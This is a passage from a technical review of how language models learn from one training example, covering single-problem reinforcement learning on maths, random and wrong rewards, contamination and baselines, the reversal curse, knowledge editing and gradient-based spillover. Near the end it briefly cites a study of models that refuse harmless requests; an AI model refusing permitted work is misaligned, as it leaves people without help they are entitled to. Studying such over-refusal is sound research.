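The label 4 is wrong too, but the untrained model sometimes gives that answer, so training had attempts to reinforce. The model learned to answer 4, and its MATH500 score ended up seven points lower than with a label it could never produce. Learning a wrong answer to one problem therefore did some harm on others, which is hard to explain if the reward only taught the model to finish its answers. Using 12.7 or 12.8 as the label made little difference, presumably because the model needs nearly the same correct solution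 to reach either number.

The Llama results are less favourable to single-problem training. Ten steps with only the entropy term raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 47.8% on MATH500 and 19.5% on average, while training on the sail problem with its usual label gave 45.8% and 19.0%. There is no sign that the answer contributed anything for this model.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how little information a reward needs to contain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 49.4% on MATH500, for 300 steps with different rewards. All the training runs used a large set of problems except one, which used a single problem:

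| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to one problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss beat the format reward by 7.6 points. This is a problem for the earlier subtraction, which treats everything beyond the format reward's gain as a result of training on the right answer. In this larger model, training on one problem was only 4.6 points better than a coin toss, a difference with a standard error of nearly three points. (The comparison isn't exact, because the coin toss used many problems.)

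A random reward should push each token up as often as down. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule. Under this rule, a push stops counting once it has changed a token's probability by a set proportion, such as 20%. If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, downward pushes stop counting at 0.72, but upward pushes always count because a probability can't reach the upper limit of 1.08. If it starts at 0.1, pushes stop counting at 0.08 and 0.12, so neither direction has an advantage. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simpler setting with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while the older algorithm REINFORCE did not.

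Among the habits that training strengthens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its solutions, although nothing runs the code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH500 answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues also raised the model's score by prompting it to use code, which suggests that the habit itself helps, rather than the model simply using code on easier problems.

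Wrong and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Training on one problem with the correct answer worked well on Qwen models but in most cases brought no gain on the others. The best-known results for single-problem training therefore come mainly from Qwen models, which also improve when rewards are random.

Code can't be the whole explanation, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that wrong or random rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never used code before or after training. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, lists three competing explanations: clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model. According to the third, the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

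### Training on the question without an answer

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem with no label and no reward. The model wrote solutions, and training lowered the entropy of its token choices, which made it more confident in the tokens it was already most likely to choose. After ten steps, its score on MATH500 had risen from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over four mathematics tests from 31.3% to 56.0%.

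That is at least as good as training on the sail problem with its label. (The table in the paper appears to compare the result with the wrong run. It lists 43.7% and 61.9% on two of the tests for reinforcement learning on one problem, but in Wang and colleagues' paper those are the scores for four problems.)

The result is also strange because Wang and colleagues had improved the same model by doing the opposite. Increasing its entropy for four steps raised its score from 51.0% to 57.2%. Neither method gave the model any information about the answer, so any mathematics in the gains must have come from the model itself. It is less clear why opposite changes both helped.

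The size of Gao and colleagues' gain is uncertain. They found that runs with identical settings could differ by a factor of two in average score, depending only on the random seed. They reported peak results and preferred a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because its greater variation gave higher peaks. A typical run may therefore score well below 78.8%. Scores also began to fall after about ten steps. Gao and colleagues describe the method as reshaping the model's probabilities rather than as learning.

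Again, the effect depended on the starting model. The average over the four tests rose from 29.6% to 37.3% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

### Test problems the model may have seen

Some of the ability a model already has on MATH500 may be memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has memorised a problem's wording may not know the answer, but it has probably seen solutions too. On an uncontaminated benchmark of calculations, only correct rewards produced stable gains, while random and wrong rewards gave small or unstable ones.

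*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and argues that such rewards switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, the paper treats every question that goes from wrong to right during training as leaked. This assumes part of its conclusion, because a model could also start solving a question by reasoning better.

Wang and colleagues' own results allow a rough check. AIME 2024 took place before the release of the Qwen2.5 models, and according to Shao and colleagues, AIME 2025 was written after the end of their training data. These are the scores in percent:

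| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, untrained | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Sail problem, entropy term only | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Sail problem, format reward | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Sail problem, correct-answer reward | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| Sail problem, entropy term only | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Sail problem, correct-answer reward | 23.8 | 10.8 |

Training with the sail problem's label raised the AIME 2024 scores by 8.7 and 11.7 points, but the AIME 2025 scores by only 2.5 and 4.1. The models' familiarity with older problems may explain the larger gains on AIME 2024, but the 2025 competition could also have been harder for them. Each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

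The other training signals did not raise the AIME 2025 score for either model. If this holds up, the part of the gain that depends on training with a correct answer is also the part that carries over to new problems. A proper test would need several hundred newly written problems, easy enough that the untrained model already solves a fair share of them.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that is not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This reduces the risk of contamination from the training problems, but the model may still have been trained on the test problems.

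### Baselines that may be too low

Every reported gain also depends on how well the researchers tested the untrained model. In their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven well-known papers, including those on one training example and on spurious rewards. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score in those evaluations.

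Other groups have measured about 64% on MATH500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 51.0% in Wang and colleagues' paper. With the higher baseline, the gain from training on the sail problem falls from 28 points to about 15. But a better test procedure might also raise the trained model's score, and Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without testing the trained models. Their comparison therefore leaves the size of the gain uncertain but does not rule out a gain.

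Changing the prompt can raise scores substantially without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the work on random rewards, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison themselves. They put the sail problem in the prompt with a solution that the model had written. These are the scores in percent:

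| Model | Use of the sail problem | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| | In the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 51.0 | 22.4 |
| | In the prompt | 75.4 | 37.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 40.2 |

For the 7B model, the prompt produced about 85% of the gain from training, both on MATH500 and on average, so the model could already do most of what it appeared to learn. For the smaller model, the prompt produced less than half of the average gain from training. The four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation software helped the 7B model much less than the prompt did, leaving its average at 21.7%. The prompt may have helped more because it included the model's own solution, which showed it how to finish an answer in its usual style.

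### What is left for the problem itself

Comparisons with a format reward and with an unusable label both suggest that the correct answer accounts for roughly seven to ten points of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain of about 37 on MATH500, and for six or seven points of its gain of about 18 on the average of six tests. The correct answer may contribute less for the 7B model, because a worked example in the prompt scores within four points of one-problem training on MATH500, and a random reward scores within five. It may contribute nothing for Llama.

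Even the gain beyond format need not come from anything particular to sails, because the circle problem produced one at least as large. The best evidence that a problem's content matters comes from a variant that asks only for the cube root of 2048. It leads to the same number as the sail problem, but the model no longer has to set up an equation and work out the constant. Training on it gave 65.4% on MATH500, no better than the format reward, and an average of 30.0%, about one point better. Nearly all of the gain beyond format disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning that leads up to the cube root. This comparison covers only one pair of problems, but it suggests that the sail problem gives the model practice in carrying out a solution with several steps, which would help on many other problems.

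## Learning one new fact: paraphrases, consequences and other languages

Results in programming and mathematics are hard to interpret because training can make a model better in general. Experiments on invented facts largely avoid this problem. A model cannot work out the name of an invented person's mother just by getting better at answering questions, so if it gives the right name after training, it must have learned the name from the training.

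Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Angela Becker's mother is Lisa Medina", about two invented people. A researcher could then test it at several distances:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| The trained sentence | "Angela Becker's mother is ..." |
| A paraphrase | "The woman who gave birth to Angela Becker is ..." |
| Another language | "Die Mutter von Angela Becker ist ..." |
| The reversed question | "Who is Lisa Medina's child?" |
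| A consequence | "Where was Angela Becker's mother born?", if the model also knows where Lisa Medina was born |
| An unrelated fact | "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" |

Completing the trained sentence is exact recall. The paraphrase and the German sentence test near transfer, because they test the same fact in different words. The model's answer about Tom Cruise should not change, so training on a fact, unlike training on a skill, can carry over too far.

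### Recall after a single exposure

*Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, a fast.ai post by Howard and Whitaker (2023), describes an odd pattern in the loss from fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions, with three passes through the data. The loss hardly changed during the second and third passes, but it dropped suddenly at the start of each, from about 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2. These drops mean that the model's typical probability for the right answer rose from 0.45 to 0.61 and then to more than 0.8.

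They suspected a bug until other developers reported the same pattern with different software. Their best explanation was that the model recognised questions it had seen only once. To test this, they varied the learning rate within each pass. In the second pass, the loss fell sharply on questions the model had first seen at a high learning rate, and much less on those it had first seen at a low one. In the companion logs, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, Llama-2-7B's loss dropped suddenly when it trained on 5,000 examples three times, but not when it trained on 15,000 examples once.

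This is evidence only of fast recall. As the model became more confident about old questions, its loss on new ones rose, although in one run its accuracy on them kept improving. Howard and Whitaker offered memorisation as a hypothesis and invited others to test it. They also guessed that paraphrasing the training data might no longer help much, because the model would get the same information from the original wording. Later experiments suggest that paraphrasing does help.

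### Fictional facts during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked step by step how a model learned and forgot new facts. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, and continued their normal training. They added 120 passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data.

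Fifteen incomplete sentences tested the model on each passage. Five came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five were supposed to require combining several of its sentences. After every training step, the researchers measured the log probability of the missing words. The model saw 40 of the passages ten times in identical form, with 100 steps between exposures. It saw another 40 ten times in different wordings, and the last 40 only once.

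After each exposure, the probability of the right words jumped and then slowly declined. The jump was largest for the exact sentences, smaller for the paraphrases and smallest for the combined questions. When the wording changed at each exposure, the gap between exact sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared. Identical repetition produced bigger jumps on all three kinds of question, but the model forgot faster. By step 2,000, it had retained about the same amount from either kind of training.

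To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues use the share $R$ of the improvement that remains $t$ steps after its last peak. It falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

With $a = 0.25$, the model loses a quarter of the original improvement between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. These are the rates for the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of training, with estimates of how many further tokens it would take to erase the improvement:

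| Wording of the passage | Test sentence | Rate $a$ | Tokens until nothing is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Exact | 0.25 | 105 billion |
| Identical | Paraphrase | 0.25 | 95 billion |
| Identical | Combined | 0.20 | 209 billion |
| Varied | Exact | 0.21 | 234 billion |
| Varied | Paraphrase | 0.23 | 87 billion |
| Varied | Combined | 0.15 | 759 billion |

The token estimates are rough because the researchers tracked forgetting for only about six billion tokens. They conclude that varied wording slows forgetting. The results support this for exact sentences at all three stages of training they tested, but less clearly for paraphrases and combined questions. For paraphrases, the forgetting rates after varied and identical wording are close. For combined questions at the latest stage, performance faded faster after varied wording (0.19) than after identical wording (0.16). The two kinds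 of wording were also tested on different sets of 40 passages.

Batch size mattered much more. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, the estimate for exact sentences after identical repetition fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Fine-tuning usually uses small batches, so a fact that a model learns this way may fade quickly if training continues on other data.

The combined questions are probably easier than they sound. In the passage about Mars, the planet's democratic system enters a transitory phase and picks up speed under the new government. In the matching test sentence, the government speeds up the transitory phase of "the Martian democratic system", which is hardly more than a paraphrase. The scores also don't show what the model would answer. If the probability of a name rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the log probability improves a great deal,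 but the model will still almost never produce the name.

### Tests of edited facts

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model, often by adjusting a small part of its weights directly. Two common benchmarks for it, zsRE and CounterFact, mainly test whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is paraphrased, and whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same. CounterFact uses deliberately false edits, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome.

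A model could pass all three checks and still place the Louvre in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, therefore built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with questions about facts up to two steps away. In their main example, the edit makes a man called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince:

| What the test covers | What the edited model should answer |
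|---|---|
| Logical implications | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names for Prince | Prince Roger Nelson also has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Earlier answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
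| Other facts about Prince | His mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods were good at changing the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, but still left plenty of room for improvement.

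An average over the six tests would be hard to interpret, because a method that changed nothing would pass the last two. Some of the expected consequences are also debatable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a footballer's move to a new team may change his country of residence, which is likely but doesn't follow logically. One of their false edits makes London the capital of France, which leaves it unclear whether London should then be in France or France should have a capital abroad. Facts about invented people avoid this difficulty, because they contradict nothing the model has already learned.

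Later tests use longer texts and facts that changed in the real world. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) uses news articles about updated facts, and some of its questions contrast the situation before and after the change. It separately measures how well the model has memorised the articles. A model that can repeat an article but still gives the outdated answer would show recall without transfer. Researchers were still working on the consequences of edits in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proposed optimising an edit jointly with related facts.

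### The reversed question

Someone who learns that Angela Becker's mother is Lisa Medina also knows who Lisa Medina's child is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models generally don't make this step after training. They wrote facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paraphrased each one 30 times without changing the order of name and description. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these texts and asked questions with new wordings. These are the percentages of exact answers:

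| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 96.7% is very good near transfer, because the model had not seen these questions during training. The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse order, the model learned nothing measurable, since it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Adding paraphrases didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders or enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

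The way supervised training works offers a plausible explanation. Training on the sentence about Angela Becker raises

$$P(\text{Lisa Medina} \mid \text{Angela Becker's mother is}).$$

To answer the reversed question, the model needs a high value for

$$P(\text{Angela Becker} \mid \text{Lisa Medina's child is}),$$

and nothing in the loss asks for that. It could only rise as a side effect of the change in the weights, and in these experiments it didn't.

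Two other results support this explanation. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a GLM model, which learns to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and report far better results on reversed questions for the same amount of computing. Editing a fact directly in a model also works in only one direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the editing method ROME, explains that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reversal need two separate edits.

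Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the same parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and the model may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

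### The same facts in the prompt

In the programming benchmark, putting a solved seed in the prompt helped much more with a retelling than supervised training on it did. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the same comparison for facts. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of statements or put the statements in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the texts in the prompt because the model handled very long prompts poorly.

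When the prompt contained the facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model answered almost all the reversed questions correctly. After fine-tuning on those facts instead, it answered almost none correctly, although guessing among the four names offered would have got about 25% right. It did worse than guessing because it always chose names that had followed a description during training. Fine-tuning had therefore changed its answers to the reversed questions, but by making those names more likely whatever the question was.

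Other datasets used made-up words, so the model couldn't have seen the facts before. One had a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another had statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. ICL did better than fine-tuning on both, though by less on the comparisons. Fine-tuning produced some correct conclusions, but Lampinen and colleagues suspect that word associations were enough for these. A model that has often seen troff with glon and glon with yomp may connect troff with yomp without any logic.

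The most realistic dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, again with made-up words. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone was better than chance even on reversed facts. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because other articles supported the same conclusion. If a model learns that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the wings are further evidence that eagles are birds. How far one fact carries over may therefore depend on how much else the model learns about the same things. On the hardest questions, about categories for which the training data gave only the parent category, ICL was hardly better than fine-tuning.

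#### Adding the consequences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues used ICL to improve fine-tuning. A language model wrote rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. It was also given each document with the whole training set in its prompt, and wrote down what followed from combining that document with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original texts and these additions. The fine-tuned model did about as well as ICL on the celebrities, and better in many of the tests with made-up words.

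This remedy is practical, but it doesn't extend what a model learns from a single sentence. Once "Lisa Medina's child is Angela Becker" is in the training data, answering the reversed question takes little more than recall or a paraphrase. Berglund and colleagues had added 30 paraphrases of each fact in the same order, and reversed examples of other facts, but neither helped the model answer reversed questions. The model seems to need training on the reversal of the fact itself.

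All of these results come from one model, and multiple-choice tests don't show what it would write without answers to choose from. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on learning a skill instead of facts. The model had to apply an invented procedure, similar to taking a derivative, to new combinations of rules. ICL again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples.

### Facts learned by rote and reached in other languages

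Paraphrasing every fact takes a lot of work. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) instead had a model memorise facts in a single form and learn later how to use them. They used GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional pairs for each of five relations, such as author or mother. In the first phase, the model memorised the pairs with a meaningless token between the names, such as "Angela Becker" and "Lisa Medina". In the second phase, it trained on some of the pairs with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They then tested whether it could answer the same question about Angela Becker, and whether it could answer when the question was worded differently.

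These are the results for the "author" relation with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Passes through the pairs in phase one | Recall after phase one | Pairs used in phase two | Correct answers with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 50 | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 50 | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 76% |

More memorisation led to better transfer. After three passes the model hadn't learned many of the facts, but between six and ten passes its recall stayed at 100% while its accuracy with new wordings still rose by nine points. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that rote learning hinders generalisation. The effect also appeared in seven other models with up to 14 billion parameters.

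In the last row of the table, eight passes over one question and its answer enabled the model to answer differently worded questions about most of the other 99 facts. The model had already memorised those facts, and the single example let it use them by teaching it that the meaningless token stood for "author". Similarly, when a model was trained on one mathematics problem, most of the improvement came from abilities it already had.

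#### German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese

To test other languages, Wu, Das and colleagues used ten English questions in phase two and then asked the model questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It answered well in all four, although it had learned the facts only in English. It rarely gave the memorised name when asked unrelated questions in those languages, so it wasn't just producing that name whenever it saw the person's name. The probability of the right answer was highest in English, followed by Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese. SFT in mathematics also carried over better from English to Spanish and German than to Japanese and Chinese.

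The researchers describe translating the questions but don't mention translating the names. If the names stayed in English, the model had to understand a Japanese question but could answer with the string of letters it had memorised. Writing the name in Japanese would be a harder test.

#### Comparisons with ordinary training and ICL

Ordinary SFT on the questions was much less accurate when the model saw only one wording. With ten wordings, both methods reached about 90% accuracy, but SFT needed about twice as many training tokens.

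Wu, Das and colleagues also report that their method beat in-context learning (ICL), which seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues. The ICL prompt contained the fact, followed immediately by a question about it, yet the model gave the right name a low probability. This is probably because Qwen2.5-1.5B is a small base model not trained to follow instructions. It may well have started its answer with other words, which would lower the probability of the name coming next. The result is weak evidence about whether larger models can use a fact in their prompt.

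In a preliminary test, accuracy on reversed questions about mothers rose from 0% to 26%. That is far more than Berglund and colleagues found, but the test covered only one relation in one model, and it is unclear why rote learning would help.

The method can also produce harmful answers. After the model had memorised who was whose mother, the researchers trained it on questions that gave the same pairs a malicious meaning, such as whom a person is abusing. The model then answered new questions of this kind with the memorised names.

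### Changes in unrelated answers

Training on one fact can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues studied this with 1,320 short texts, most of them strange in some way. One describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model sometimes described polluted water, sand or human skin as vermilion.

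The texts use twelve keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. Each keyword ends 110 different texts, which range from plain true statements to words in random order. The researchers inserted one text at a time into a model's normal training, where it replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They repeated this separately for all 1,320 texts. To measure the unwanted spread, which they call priming, they compared the probability of the keyword $k$ before and after training, in sentences $c$ on the same theme:

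$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}\right].$$

A high score doesn't always mean that many answers change. If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, but the model would still give that answer only once in a hundred times. Training on the text about vermilion affected questions about colours much more than questions about countries or jobs, though it had some effect on those too.

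This is almost the opposite of the reversal curse. A model trained on one sentence may show no sign of knowing its logical equivalent, yet use a word from the original sentence to answer questions about something else. The change seems to depend more on which words tend to follow which kinds of phrase than on what the sentence implies. The fine-tuned Gemini model that preferred certain names after any description behaved much the same way.

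#### Predicting and reducing the spread

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Training usually led to priming if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and to very little above that. Each keyword appears in 110 texts, so the pattern can't come from some words being rarer than others. It held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures spaced 20 batches apart were enough to produce it. When the text was placed in the prompt instead of being trained on, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

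Sun and colleagues don't know why surprise has this effect. A surprising word requires a larger change in probability, so memorising it might cause more side effects. Memorisation and priming did increase together during the first few steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

One of the two ways they found to reduce priming was to rewrite a text so that intermediate ideas led up to the keyword, which made it less surprising. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in the other two models, while the models still learned the original text. Since the keyword and the content stayed the same, this is good evidence that surprise contributes to priming. Ordinary paraphrases and added logical consequences reduced priming less.

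The researchers found the other method by accident. They discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and kept the rest. In PaLM-2, this lowered priming by a median of 96%, left memorisation nearly intact and made the model no worse at predicting Wikipedia text. However, they measured memorisation by the keyword's probability after its original text, which doesn't show whether the model could still answer a paraphrased question. Discarding the largest changes might remove useful transfer as well as priming.

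### Reinforcement learning and new facts

The experiments above trained models by next-token prediction or SFT, or edited their weights directly. Their results therefore apply to supervised training, and none of the experiments included a comparison with reinforcement learning.

Such a comparison would be hard to set up, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't easily teach an invented fact. A model that has never read about Angela Becker would have to guess the name Lisa Medina before it could earn a reward.

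The closest available evidence is Shenfeld and colleagues' test on natural disasters from 2025. Self-distillation, which amounts to a form of reinforcement learning, did better than SFT on indirect questions. But its reward comes from a teacher that already has the facts, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning could achieve with a reward that only checks the final answer.

To test this directly, researchers could first use SFT until the model names Lisa Medina in some of its attempts. They could then continue with SFT on one copy and switch to GRPO on another until both recall the fact equally well, and ask both who Lisa Medina's child is.

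## Following one example's effect through the gradient

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on the maze problem changes those weights, so it can also change the model's answers about railways or about Tom Cruise's mother. For one small training step, a short calculation gives the size and direction of each of these changes.

Let $L(x)$ be the loss on a training example $x$. The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ lists how fast this loss rises as each weight increases. One step of gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

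$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L(x).$$

A small change in the weights changes the loss on another example $x'$ by about $\nabla L(x') \cdot \Delta\theta$. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Substituting the training step gives

$$\Delta L(x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(x') \cdot \nabla L(x).$$

If training on $x$ and training on $x'$ would change the weights in the same way, the inner product is positive and training on $x$ lowers the loss on $x'$. If the inner product is zero, training on $x$ has no effect on the loss on $x'$, and if it is negative, training on $x$ raises that loss.

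As an invented example, suppose a model has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and answers questions that each have two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$. It gives the right answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2$. Both weights start at zero, so every question starts with a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. One step on the first question, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weights to 0.1 and 0.05:

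| Question | Features | Gradient | Inner product | Predicted change in loss | Actual change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, 1) | (−1, −0.5) | 1.25 | −0.125 | −0.117 | 0.562 |
| Similar | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.100 | −0.095 | 0.550 |
| Dissimilar | (−1, 2) | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Conflicting | (−1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.25 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 0.488 |

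A lower learning rate would not make this training more selective. Raising $z$ by 1 on the trained question raises it by 0.8 on the similar question and lowers it by 0.2 on the conflicting one, however small the steps.

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a related result for more complicated models. Under certain conditions, if the gradients of the training examples overlap enough with those of other inputs, fine-tuning must change the outputs on those inputs by some minimum amount, even when the weights hardly move. In their experiments, this overlap predicted the side effects of training, while the distance between the inputs did not. Two problems with very different wording could therefore affect each other strongly. The proof uses squared error instead of the usual language-model loss, and the experiments use only linear and simple nonlinear models.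 The result is compatible with the KL explanation of forgetting, which concerns how far a model's outputs move, not its weights.

### Three factors in one step

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a training step into three factors. For a model that outputs a single token, the change in its log probabilities on $x'$ after a step on the prompt $x$ with the answer $y$ is

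$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y).$$

- $G$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer. With three possible tokens at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first one correct, the gap is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Once the correct token reaches 0.99, the gap is tiny, and the example hardly changes anything any more, including other answers.
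- $K$ contains the inner products of the gradients on the two inputs. These are gradients of the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The larger $K$ is, the more a step on $x$ affects $x'$.
- $A$ depends only on the model's current prediction on $x'$. It turns changes in the raw scores into changes in log probabilities, which have to stay consistent with a total probability of one.

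For longer answers, the effects of all the training tokens add up, and $K$ depends on the answers as well as the prompts. The formula can therefore show how training on one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same question.

Ren and Sutherland first illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4. By the end of training, it gave images of 4 an unusually high probability of being a 9.

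Calculating $K$ for a language model takes a great deal of compute, because it involves the gradient of every possible token's score with respect to every weight. Ren and Sutherland computed only a lower bound on its size. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each answer. That may work for refusals, which often begin in a recognisable way, but the first token of a program reveals little about its algorithm.

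### Rephrased and unrelated answers

To see how training on one answer affects others, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. After every 100 examples, they measured the probability of various answers to 500 of the training prompts. The models had trained on only one of these answers to each prompt:

| Answer to a training prompt | Its probability during SFT |
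|---|---|
| The answer used in training | Rose throughout |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of that answer | Rose slightly, then fell |
| A random English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell |
| The training answer with its words shuffled | Fell throughout |
| The training answer to a different prompt | Rose throughout, but more slowly |

They explain the second and third rows by two opposing effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar texts through $K$, but it also lowers the probability of everything else, because the probabilities must add up to one. As the model learns the answer, the gap shrinks and the first effect weakens until the second dominates. This can't be the whole explanation, since the gap multiplies both effects. Which tokens still have a gap may matter more. Once the model has learned the general style of the answers, it mainly has their exact wording left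 to learn, and making one wording more likely makes the others less likely.

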